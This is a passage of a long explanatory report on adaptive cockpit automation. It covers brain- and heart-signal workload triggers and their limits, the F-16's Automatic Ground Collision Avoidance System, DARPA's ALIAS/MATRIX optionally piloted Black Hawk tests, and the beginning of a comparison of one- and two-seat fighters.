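It is less clear why the loop helped. Negative feedback was supposed to keep engagement near the student's baseline, but engagement varied almost as much as it did under positive feedback, which was meant to disturb it. Under negative feedback the index averaged 8.12 during manual tracking and 11.83 during automatic tracking, a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 3.9 under positive feedback.

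The benefit also did not appear in a busier task. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had students perform a tracking task, manage fuel, watch gauges for automation failures and remember the readings on other displays. They analysed data from 36 students, half with EEG control and half yoked to them. The two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload, and average tracking error was slightly higher with EEG control.

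The only benefit was in situation awareness. Among students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they relied too readily on automation, those whose automation followed a partner's schedule remembered the displays poorly, while those with EEG control did about as well as everyone else.

Tracking was the only manual task in Prinzel's experiment, so reallocating it changed nearly all of the student's physical work, but in Bailey's it was one of several tasks. Prinzel also set the baseline while students sat quietly, whereas Bailey and colleagues set it during practice. Either difference could have affected the results, and a cockpit is more like Bailey's experiment.

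Bailey and colleagues then replaced the EEG with a button that automated tracking for ten seconds. Students with the button rated their workload higher (73.5) than yoked students who got the same periods of help without choosing them (60.5), and they managed fuel worse. An automatic trigger can therefore save the effort of deciding when to ask for help, but so would a fixed schedule.

In a 2007 experiment, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory detected high workload with a classifier, a program that learns from examples, instead of a fixed formula. People supervised several simulated uncrewed aircraft and had to pick out targets on radar images in time. When the classifier, a neural network trained on their brain, heart and eye signals, detected high workload, the aircraft slowed down. Wilson and Russell reported that this improved performance more than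 slowing the aircraft at random times. The operators kept all their tasks and got more time to do them, but a crew evading a missile can't be given extra time.

### People, days and movement

A reading that indicates overload in one pilot may be normal in another. NASA's personal baseline and the Air Force's individually trained classifier both address this, but both require a calibration session. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a newer learned model for classifying workload from EEG, still describes variation between people, tasks and settings as an obstacle. It uses recordings from tasks with an easy and a hard version. A model that can tell these apart has not learned to recognise overload, since a pilot may do the hard version well.

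Signals also change from day to day in the same person. James Christensen and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded EEG from trained participants on five days within a month. All three classifiers performed significantly worse across days, though changes to the method recovered much of the loss. An air force could recalibrate the system before each flight, but a calibration done on the ground may not stay accurate after hours in the air.

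Movement is a more immediate problem. Muscles in the jaw and neck produce voltages that overlap with the beta band, so a pilot tensing against G-forces could appear highly engaged. Heart rate rises with physical strain as well as mental load. To limit interference, NASA's software discarded any stretch of about 2.5 seconds in which the voltage was too high for more than a quarter of the time. This typically removed less than 1% of the data from students sitting at a desk. In a dogfight, when the pilot needs help, it could remove most of the data.

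### When help changes the signal

A pilot who is working hard doesn't necessarily need help. Miller and Dorneich point out that some tasks normally involve agitation and heavy thinking, and that an even workload may be undesirable when the amount of information is unusually large or small. A pilot concentrating on a difficult attack could have the same high engagement index as one who is close to losing control of the situation, and NASA's loop would then take a task from both.

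They also describe a problem that arises once automation takes over a task. The pilot's workload falls, so the sensors indicate that the pilot can take the task back, even though it is as hard as before. Suppose automation takes over when workload exceeds 12 points. A threat raises the pilot's workload to 14, and automation lowers it to 9. If the same threshold is used to hand the task back, the pilot gets it back at once, workload returns to 14 and the cycle repeats.

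One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for giving help than for withdrawing it. If the task returns only when workload falls below 8, the pilot in this example keeps the help. But if automation lowers workload by 7 points instead of 5, the reading drops to 7 and the cycle starts again. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds must be at least as large as the drop in workload that the help produces, which varies with the task and the pilot. Miller and Dorneich suggest hysteresis for changes to displays, where mistakes are less serious.

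To address the return of tasks, they propose tracking the task context with other sensors. The software could then estimate the pilot's workload with the task handed back, which in the last case is 7 + 7 = 14, and leave the task with the automation. The Munich helicopter associate's task-based estimate could support this calculation, and a later US Army experiment used a workload model instead of live physiological measurements.

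NASA's experiments allowed oscillation because frequent switching was the sign of a good index. In Prinzel's study, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control an average of 69 times in 16 minutes under negative feedback, or about once every 14 seconds. Students could tolerate that while tracking a drifting circle with a joystick, but a pilot would have to keep checking whether the automation was flying the aircraft.

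### Tests in flight and in realistic cockpits

*On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) provides the most relevant recent evidence on movement. Researchers recorded brain, heart and eye signals from nine commercial pilots doing computer tasks in a laboratory, in level flight and in 2G manoeuvres. They trained a model to distinguish the pilots' errors from their correct responses. With EEG, the model was right about 88% of the time in flight, almost as often as in the laboratory. It was right about 83% of the time with eye tracking and close to chance with heart signals.

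This is encouraging for EEG, although fighters can pull several times as much G. But detecting an error is different from detecting overload, and the model did not control anything on the aircraft.

Even 88% accuracy would be low for a trigger that takes tasks away, because a pilot could ignore an unneeded reminder but not an unneeded change in who was flying. Suppose that a pilot needs help at 50 of every 1,000 checks, and that the model is right 88% of the time both when help is needed and when it isn't. It would detect 44 of the 50 cases but also raise 114 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its interventions would be unnecessary.

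Recent closed-loop systems mostly adapt guidance or training. *AdaptiveCoPilot* estimated workload from blood oxygen in the brain, measured with infrared light, and changed the form and amount of its guidance. Eight licensed pilots doing preflight tasks in a virtual-reality cockpit finished faster with it than with unadapted or randomly changing guidance. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) applies the idea to flight training, where a wrong estimate may disrupt a lesson but can't endanger an aircraft.

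Military programs have been similarly cautious. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit used its pilot-state monitor only in a simulator, and Miller and Dorneich write that DARPA's work on adapting computers to users' mental state focused almost exclusively on changing displays. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that brain, heart or eye signals control the division of tasks in any operational military aircraft.

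## Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and then returns control to the pilot. It does this without requesting the pilot's approval, and it does not measure the pilot's state. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, after nearly three decades of research with NASA and Lockheed Martin.

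Pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. Engineers call this controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had already put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots can't respond to warnings, and conscious pilots often found that the warnings came too early and learned to ignore them or switched them off.

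### A blackout over Arizona

In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn on a training flight over Arizona. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the turn reached up to 8.4 times the force of gravity. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from his own aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, with growing alarm. The cockpit's audible warning sounded "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up".

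Around the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

### From a terrain map to a pull-up

Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 briefing by the project's NASA manager, sets out most of the process:

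1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on it.
2. The software scans the terrain ahead and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance, which turns the landscape into a simple profile.
3. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, allowing for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
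4. It compares this path with the terrain profile plus a safety buffer. As the danger grows, two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other, and the pilot hears a warning.
5. When the predicted path meets the buffered profile, the flight controls roll the wings level and pull up at 5g.
6. Once the aircraft will clear the terrain, the system returns control and notifies the pilot.

The system activates based on available reaction time, which is how long it can delay the recovery before the aircraft could no longer clear the ground. If the recovery started at zero, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. Burns said the team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

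For a dive towards flat ground with the wings already level, a simplified formula is:

available reaction time = (height − height lost in the pull-up) / rate of descent

The following example assumes a constant speed of 400 knots and a net pull of 4g, which is the 5g recovery minus gravity, so the pull-up follows a circle with a radius of about 3,540 feet.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up (feet) | Height with 0.8 seconds left (feet) | Time left at 2,240 feet (seconds) |
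|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 | 150 | 19 |
| 30° | 470 | 740 | 5.2 |
| 60° | 1,770 | 2,240 | 0.8 |

A system that always acted at 2,240 feet would save the pilot in the steepest dive but interrupt the shallowest one 19 seconds before the last chance to recover. A height of 740 feet would remove most of the interruptions, but the aircraft in the 60° dive would crash. This is why Skoog considered time a better measure than distance. The F-22 program nevertheless kept the automatic recovery and replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

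### Preventing crashes comes last

The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and prevent collisions. This order determines what the software does in uncertain cases. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that the software does nothing if it can't establish that the danger is real and that a recovery would help.

The first requirement covers cases in which the avoidance manoeuvre could itself cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that leads the system to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it depends on and stays inactive if any of it has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

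The second requirement is mainly about false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots turn the system off. Ranking collision prevention last may therefore save more lives. A system that could prevent every crash, but that one pilot in ten switched off, would protect fewer people than one that prevented 98% of crashes and stayed on.

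In 1995, researchers tested when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and to start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. Their limit was about 1.5 seconds of available reaction time. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts later should not feel like interference.

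*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) requires the automatic recovery to use the strongest command allowed and to follow a path that touches the protected zone around the terrain without entering it. A gentler pull-up would have to start sooner, when the pilot might still be lining up a target.

Waiting until the last moment also means that Auto GCAS does not have to diagnose the pilot's condition, as systems triggered by brain or heart signals must. If the pilot has not pulled up by then, the system takes over and flies the same recovery whether the cause is a blackout, disorientation or distraction.

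### How the pilot can overrule it

The takeover is a forced handoff, but the pilot keeps some control. Before a risky part of the flight, he can choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the safety buffers for very low flying and gives less protection. He can also switch the system off. He can interrupt a recovery, or pull harder than 5g during one. If he is disoriented but still conscious, he can start a recovery himself.

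These are much the same controls that had won over US Navy aircrew in the survey around 1990. As with the recovery proposed for the Cognitive Cockpit, a disoriented pilot could still cancel an automatic recovery by mistake. The designers accepted that risk so that pilots could stop a faulty recovery.

### Aircraft and saves

| Aircraft | Status |
|---|---|
| US F-16s, Block 40 and later | In service since 2014, on more than 600 aircraft by 2016 |
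| Older US F-16s | Fielding expected from 2020; analog flight computers needed new digital cards |
| F-35 | In service since 2019 |
| F-22 | Version with a preset altitude |
| US Navy F/A-18E/F and EA-18G | Installation due to begin, as of September 2026 |
| Israeli F-16s | Contract announced in December 2026 |

Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy plans to install the system on those aircraft. The Israeli contract is worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

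The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli business, gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026. The company's count is probably more recent. Both counts include one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one jet was a two-seater.

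All of these saves involved F-16s. Asia Times reported in about 2020 that 92% of the US Air Force's F-35As had the software but that it had not yet saved one. Installation had begun only about a year earlier, so the lack of saves is weak evidence about how well the system works on the F-35.

A save is stronger evidence than most measurements in cockpit automation research. The flight data show where the jet was heading and how little time remained, so investigators don't have to rely on the pilot's opinion of whether the system helped. Some uncertainty remains when the pilot also pulls up. In the first save, in November 2014, the system began pulling an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack, and the pilot then pulled 7g himself. The jet recovered about 1,300 feet higher than it would have with the automatic pull-up alone. Burns said that the time left at activation is too short for a pilot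 to recover unaided, which suggests that this pilot would have hit the ground without the system.

### Limits and possible failures

The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain, a design estimate based on past accidents rather than a success rate measured in service. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Those flights are good evidence that the recovery works once triggered, but weaker evidence of how often the system would trigger wrongly over years of ordinary flying, because the test pilots were diving at the ground on purpose.

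The FAA VAIL Project states that no F-16 with Auto GCAS has flown into terrain in more than eight years. It lists no accident records and does not explain how it would classify a crash with the system switched off or inactive. The design also has known gaps. Auto GCAS does not act during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and its map of terrain heights may not include a new mast or building.

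The pull-up can also take the jet into the path of another aircraft. The laboratory has developed an automatic system for avoiding midair collisions and a combined version that checks for both ground and midair collisions.

Pilots could undermine the system's protection by trusting it too much. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) warn that pilots who expect the system always to save them may fly more aggressively. The chevrons could help them do this by showing how close they can go. Saves would then rise along with close calls, so air forces should also track how often the system activates per flight hour.

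### What the pilots thought

Pilots resisted Auto GCAS at first because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards program for US government employees. The first save, a few weeks after installation began, changed many minds.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each and looked for common themes in the transcripts. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in tests, and the chevrons, which helped them anticipate a takeover. They liked the manoeuvre, a wings-level 5g pull-up, because it matched their training.

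These interviews explain the test pilots' reasons well, but they can't show how widely other pilots shared them. Test pilots know far more about a system than the squadrons that receive it. Also, Skoog, who co-wrote the study, had managed the project.

*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined what operational fighter pilots' trust in the system depended on. Survey data from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots were also used to test a standard model of technology acceptance, in which ease of use had a significant but only medium-sized effect. This is plausible for a system most pilots will never have to operate.

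### Why this takeover was acceptable

Four features probably account for most of the acceptance of Auto GCAS. The system does one narrow job. Its trigger is geometric, so it doesn't have to infer what the pilot is thinking or define degraded performance, which the pilots who objected to Britain's earlier "safety net" had doubted anyone could do. It intervenes briefly, taking about five and a half seconds to pull up from the 60° dive in the example. Finally, nobody disputes its goal, because no pilot wants to hit the ground. Because Auto GCAS has all four features, its success can't show which of them matter most.

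Some of these conditions are harder to meet when avoiding other aircraft, because another jet, unlike terrain, may turn. The laboratory's air collision system chooses among nine manoeuvres instead of one, and the aircraft exchange data to coordinate their movements. Its designers built it for training flights, where every aircraft can carry the necessary equipment, whereas an enemy fighter would not share its position or plans.

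Missile evasion is harder to hand over to automation than ground collision avoidance. Nearly all pilots still want to survive, but the trigger depends on sensors that an enemy is trying to deceive, and the last safe moment is hard to calculate because the missile can change course. The task is also broader, because a hard turn affects the attack and the formation, and the pilot then has to work out where the other aircraft have gone. Releasing flares is easier to hand over because it is brief and doesn't change the flight path.

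Choosing a target or abandoning an attack meets almost none of the conditions. There is often no moment by which every competent pilot would have acted, so a pilot who has done nothing may be waiting deliberately. Two good pilots could also weigh the same target against the same risk and decide differently, so software that overruled either of them would be replacing the pilot's judgement rather than correcting a lapse.

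## ALIAS and the optionally piloted Black Hawk

In 2014 DARPA started the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a program to reduce the crew an aircraft needs. Auto GCAS flies a fighter for a few seconds at a time, whereas ALIAS automation was meant to be able to fly an aircraft from takeoff to landing. The program led to an optionally piloted version of the Black Hawk, the US Army's main transport helicopter. This version can fly with two pilots, one or none. Tests have demonstrated flight with nobody on board, but there is far less evidence on whether one pilot can use the automation to do the work of two.

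### A removable kit

New avionics or software can cost tens of millions of dollars per aircraft, according to DARPA's *ALIAS Seeks to Provide Portable, Flexible Advanced Autopilot Capabilities* (2014). DARPA instead wanted a removable kit that would add a high level of automation to aircraft already in service. The kit would carry out a planned mission even if some of the aircraft's systems failed, and the pilot would become "a mission supervisor". DARPA set three technical goals:

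- The kit should operate the aircraft with as little modification as possible, ideally using only equipment inside the cockpit.
- Engineers should be able to adapt it quickly to the procedures and handling of a new type of aircraft.
- The pilot should be able to set goals and change plans without constantly watching the basic flying.

The last goal conflicts with the results of US Navy laboratory experiments, in which people who left a task to automation soon became poor at noticing its failures. ALIAS therefore had to detect most problems itself.

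In March 2015 DARPA awarded contracts to Aurora Flight Sciences, Lockheed Martin and the helicopter maker Sikorsky (DARPA, *ALIAS Prepares for Accelerated Take-Off*, 2015). Lockheed bought Sikorsky later that year.

### A robot arm or a computer under the floor

Aurora built a robot that took the copilot's place in the cockpit. Its arm turned dials, flipped switches and moved the throttles, while a camera on the arm checked the settings. Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane* reports that the pilot could give the robot orders by tablet or voice, for example to change altitude. In some aircraft the robot gripped the control yoke.

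This approach required little change to the aircraft. Aurora's program manager, Jessica Duda, said her team had 30 days to adapt the system to a new type of aircraft. Fitting it to another aircraft with the same cockpit would then take less than a day. The heaviest version weighed 250 pounds, about as much as the copilot and seat it replaced.

In a Boeing 737 simulator, the robot used the airliner's own automatic landing system to land as if the pilot were incapacitated. Aurora Flight Sciences' *Robotic Co-Pilot Autonomously Flies and Lands a Simulated Boeing 737* (2017) adds that the robot had flown an automated landing in a real Diamond DA42, a small twin-engine aeroplane, with a safety pilot on board. The landing was to a simulated site at an altitude of 3,000 feet.

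Sikorsky connected its MATRIX software to the aircraft's mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems. The equipment fitted under the cabin floor, so both seats stayed free. Pilots could use the same tablet to fly aeroplanes and helicopters, according to DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016). Both companies flew their systems on two aircraft in the program's second phase, and DARPA then chose Sikorsky for the third phase.

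For the Black Hawk, Sikorsky moved away from a removable kit and rebuilt an old UH-60A with fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer that moves the rotor controls. MATRIX can send the same kind of signals, so a handoff only changes whether the computer follows the pilot's commands or MATRIX's. But most of the Army's Black Hawks have mechanical controls, and replacing those controls is a much bigger job than putting a robot in the copilot's seat.

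### Goals from the human, flying from the software

Lockheed Martin's *MATRIX Technology* lists takeoff, route planning, obstacle avoidance, choosing a landing site and landing among the things the software can do. In a typical flight, the work proceeds as follows:

1. A person enters a goal on the tablet, such as a destination.
2. MATRIX works out a flight plan from the goal, the distance and the terrain.
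3. It flies the plan, uses sensors to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, and steers around obstacles.
4. If a system fails, MATRIX follows an emergency procedure or changes the plan.
5. The person can change the goal or the route at any time. A pilot on board can also steer with the control sticks or take over completely.

The human decides where the helicopter should go and why, and MATRIX works out how to get there. Because the human states the goal, MATRIX doesn't have to infer it, whereas the Army's associate of the 1990s was meant to.

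### One resupply mission with two, one or no pilots

In October 2022, a Black Hawk with nobody on board carried a 2,600-pound load on a 40-foot sling for 30 minutes at 100 knots. Near the landing site, a ground operator responded to a simulated threat by taking control with a tablet and a secure radio. The operator had the helicopter release its load, land nearby and pick up a manikin representing a casualty. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022) describes the flight.

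The right-hand column of the table is based on that demonstration. The other two show how crews would probably divide the same mission.

| Task | Two pilots, MATRIX off | One pilot, MATRIX flying | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the destination | The crew, from its orders | The pilot, on the tablet | People on the ground |
| Plan the route | Both pilots | MATRIX, and the pilot can change it | MATRIX |
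| Fly and avoid obstacles | One pilot flies, both look out | MATRIX, and the pilot supervises | MATRIX |
| Talk to the troops | The pilot who isn't flying | The pilot | The ground operator |
| Respond to the threat | The aircraft's commander decides | The pilot decides | The ground operator decides |
| Release the load | One of the pilots | The pilot | MATRIX, on the operator's command |
| Land near the casualty | The pilot who is flying | MATRIX, at a site the pilot accepts | MATRIX, at a site the operator chooses |
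| Handle a system failure | Both pilots, with a checklist | MATRIX, and the pilot can take over | MATRIX |

With one pilot, MATRIX does most of the flying, but the pilot has to do everything else that two people used to share. Near the landing site, the pilot has to talk to the troops, assess the threat and approve a place to land at about the same time. If MATRIX fails then, the pilot also has to fly.

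In a crew of two, one pilot could watch the automation while the other uses the radio. If a pilot watching the automation takes one second to step in and a busy pilot takes five, roughly in line with McDaniel's estimate for fighters, a helicopter at 100 knots travels about 170 feet before the watching pilot reacts and about 840 feet before the busy one does.

Without a crew on board, some of the crew's work moves to the ground and some doesn't get done. In the demonstration, a monitor radioed the manikin's vital signs to a medical team, but nobody in the cabin could have treated a real patient who got worse.

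### Adaptable automation

MATRIX is adaptable automation, because a person decides how much of the work it does. Before a flight with nobody on board, a pilot turns a cockpit switch from "two" to "zero" and gets out. In Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022), Sikorsky test pilot Benjamin Williamson said that pilots on board will be able to switch between autonomous and piloted flight "at any point of their mission". The Army calls the concept "Mission Adaptive Autonomy", but the pilot still makes the change.

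Changing its own plans, for example to fly around an obstacle, doesn't make MATRIX adaptive automation, because it was already doing the flying and planning.

Accident prevention could be an exception. Williamson also said that ALIAS would automatically detect and prevent dangerous situations. If the software steered the helicopter away from a hillside while a pilot was flying by hand, it would be forcing a handoff, as Auto GCAS does. But he was describing a future capability, and no published account of the flights mentions such a takeover.

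There is also no sign that MATRIX measures a pilot's workload and takes on more tasks when it rises. A pilot too busy to use the tablet will therefore get no extra help, which is the usual weakness of adaptable automation.

### Tests from 2018 to 2022

In October 2018, Lieutenant Colonel Carl Ott, an Army test pilot, flew a Sikorsky S-76B helicopter with MATRIX at Fort Eustis, Virginia. He had first used the tablet three days earlier. DARPA (2018) reports that the hour-long flight included low flying over terrain, takeoffs and landings in confined areas, and avoiding wires. The helicopter also adjusted its landing to miss a vehicle and hovered for several minutes. Graham Drozeski, who managed the program, pointed out that hovering in a difficult wind takes up a human pilot's attention. TWZ's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight* adds that Sikorsky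 had left the helicopter's main systems intact in case the pilots needed to take over.

The Black Hawk first flew with nobody on board on 5 February 2022, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. It ran through its checklist, started its engines, flew for 30 minutes, landed and shut itself down. During the flight it also replanned its route around buildings in a simulated city, using sensor readings supplied by software. The exercise tested how MATRIX responds to obstacles, but not whether its sensors can detect them. DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022) mentions a second flight two days later.

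The resupply demonstrations took place at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, on 12, 14 and 18 October 2022, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA's Autonomous Black Hawk Flies Logistics and Rescue Missions* (2022). Besides the sling-load mission, the helicopter carried 400 units of real and simulated blood for 83 miles and flew through a valley as low as 200 feet. The three flights totaled 2.4 hours. They were more realistic than the February flight, with real terrain and a real load under the helicopter, but they still did not involve an enemy.

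### Soldiers, Marines and the H-60Mx

In later demonstrations, people who were not pilots used the tablet. At Northern Strike, an exercise in Michigan in August 2025, a National Guard soldier used it to command the Black Hawk on cargo flights, a parachute drop of supplies and a medical evacuation drill. Pilots may have been on board as a precaution, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA's Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026).

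A US Marine Corps team visited Sikorsky in Connecticut the same year and used a tablet to order a Black Hawk eight miles away to take off and deliver a load. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) also describes a simulator session in which military pilots flew by hand with MATRIX as a "virtual co-pilot". They changed their route in flight to see how well MATRIX replanned, and landed in confined spaces and in brownout, when dust thrown up by the rotor hides the ground. This session was closer to reduced-crew flying than the demonstrations with nobody on board, but Lockheed Martin gives no workload scores or error counts.

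In October 2024 DARPA paid Sikorsky $6 million to install MATRIX on an experimental Army Black Hawk that already had fly-by-wire controls. Lockheed Martin's *DARPA Taps Sikorsky to Add Autonomy to U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024) says the Army would evaluate everything from single-pilot operation to flight with nobody on board. The Army received the aircraft, called the H-60Mx, at Fort Eustis on 19 March 2026.

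Army test pilots and engineers planned to examine how well people can control the H-60Mx from the ground and how it performs on complex missions by itself. Aviation Today's *Army Accepts First Optionally-Piloted Black Hawk* reports that it will also be the main test aircraft for the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler, a planned autonomy kit for hundreds of Black Hawks that the Army also wants to build into future aircraft designs. The Army has returned to DARPA's original idea of a kit. As of early December 2026, there are no public results from the Army's tests.

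### A Black Hawk without a cockpit

In October 2025, Sikorsky announced the S-70UAS U-Hawk, a Black Hawk with no cockpit. It converted a UH-60L by replacing the cockpit with clamshell doors and a loading ramp. This gives the U-Hawk 25% more cargo space and lets vehicles drive in through the nose. A year later, Sikorsky still expected the first flight in 2026, according to *Sikorsky quer manter o Black Hawk em operação até 2070* (Valduga, 2026).

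The U-Hawk has static automation, because no crew can take over flying from inside it. People on the ground still choose its missions. The design avoids the problem of handing control back to an inattentive pilot, but it also prevents a commander from adding a pilot for a mission that needs one.

Near Earth Autonomy, a competitor, is converting UH-60L Black Hawks for an Army cargo initiative while keeping them optionally piloted. On 19 November 2026, its helicopter took off and landed by itself at Tullahoma, Tennessee, followed the terrain at 300 feet, and checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators more than 45 nautical miles away sent it commands to hold. The company wants the helicopter to carry up to 8,000 pounds without a crew or constant contact with the ground (Ryan, 2026, *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*).

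### Company claims and measurements

Rich Benton, who heads Sikorsky, said in 2024 that autonomous aircraft would reduce pilots' workload and "dramatically improve flight safety". Both claims are plausible, because a pilot who doesn't have to hold a hover can attend to other things, and fatigue doesn't affect software. But neither Sikorsky nor DARPA has published a comparison of workload or accidents with and without MATRIX.

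Lockheed Martin's main figure for the optionally piloted Black Hawk is more than 700 hours of autonomous flight by August 2025. The company doesn't say how often a pilot had to take over during those hours, or why. Even with no serious failures, 700 hours would be too few to establish that the system is safe, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about one every 230 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. The flights of 5 February and October 2022, which had nobody on board to correct a mistake, total only about three hours.

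The evidence on emergencies is also limited. DARPA (2026) writes that MATRIX has shown it can handle a whole mission, "including responding to simulated system failures". Engineers choose simulated failures in advance, so these tests can't show how the software would deal with a failure that nobody had thought of.

The best public source of workload data is a NASA flight test described in *Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024). NASA research pilots flew the S-76B towards planned traffic conflicts in which the optionally piloted Black Hawk was the intruder. The pilots wore sensors that recorded brain activity, heart rate and gaze, and after each encounter they rated their workload from 1 to 10 on the tablet. The data cover 64 encounters.

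| Who flew the avoidance manoeuvre | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Automation, after the pilot pressed a button | 24 |
| Automation, without the pilot's consent | 12 |
| The pilot, by hand | 18 |
| Nobody, because the pilot only had to monitor the flight | 10 |

The test was designed to evaluate two NASA programs for avoiding other aircraft, so it can't establish how much work MATRIX saves. The pilots did not fly the same encounters without MATRIX or with a different number of crew. When pilots responded by pressing a button, the other aircraft was nearly always still far away, while pilots who flew by hand were avoiding closer traffic. A lower workload with the button could therefore come from having more time.

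The 12 manoeuvres without consent don't make the system adaptive either, because the researchers assigned the job to the automation before each run and the pilot's role was to monitor it.

Two of the four people who wrote the study work for a Lockheed Martin laboratory, which is using such data to develop software that estimates a pilot's state. If that software becomes reliable enough, Sikorsky could use it to trigger MATRIX, but developers would first have to solve the problems with brain and heart signals found in earlier experiments.

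### Smaller crews in combat

No public test has shown that one pilot with MATRIX can do what a two-pilot Black Hawk crew does in combat. The demonstrations with nobody on board cannot show this either, because they leave out the hardest part of single-pilot flying, which is sharing work with the automation and taking over when it fails.

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes an early simulation in which test pilots flew military helicopters with advanced cockpits. They rated their workload as higher when flying alone, despite the new technology. MATRIX can do much more of the flying than those cockpits could, so the increase might now be smaller. But the second pilot also does work that is harder to automate, such as talking to troops and questioning a bad decision.

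A convincing test would have crews of one and two fly the same missions against a simulated enemy, with some unexpected failures. The researchers would compare missed threats, navigation errors, time to regain control and helicopters lost. The H-60Mx is well suited to this because the same aircraft can fly with either crew.

For cargo flights, the Army may have little reason to keep even one pilot. A helicopter with nobody on board risks no crew and never has to hand control back to a pilot in flight, but it depends more on its radio link. In the October 2022 mission, the operator could divert the helicopter from the threat only because the radio worked. If an enemy had jammed the radio, MATRIX might have continued to the original landing site, whereas a pilot on board could have seen the danger and turned away.

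Single-pilot flying matters more for missions that carry troops, where flying without a pilot would still put lives at risk. The soldiers would depend on a single pilot to notice MATRIX's errors, and that pilot might be on the radio when one occurred.

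## Two-seat and single-seat combat aircraft

Fighter designers had to choose between one and two crew members long before the Black Hawk's designers did. Most day fighters had one seat, while fighters for night and bad weather often had two, according to *Technical and tactical aspects of the cockpit configuration*. New radars and guided weapons gave the second crew member more to do in the 1950s and 1960s, and computers later took over much of that work. Some air forces then removed the second seat, but others kept it in nearly identical aircraft.

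### What the second person does

The second crew member is called a weapon systems officer in the US Air Force's F-15E, a radar intercept officer in the Navy's F-14 and a bombardier/navigator in its A-6. On a night attack in an F-15E, this officer typically makes a radar map of the target area, finds the target with an infrared camera and keeps a laser on it until the bomb hits. The officer also talks on the radio, watches for missiles and aircraft, checks the pilot's flying and helps decide whether to continue.

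Automation has absorbed some of these jobs more completely than others.

| Job | What has taken over much of it | What a second person can still add |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Satellite navigation and moving maps | Noticing that someone entered the wrong destination |
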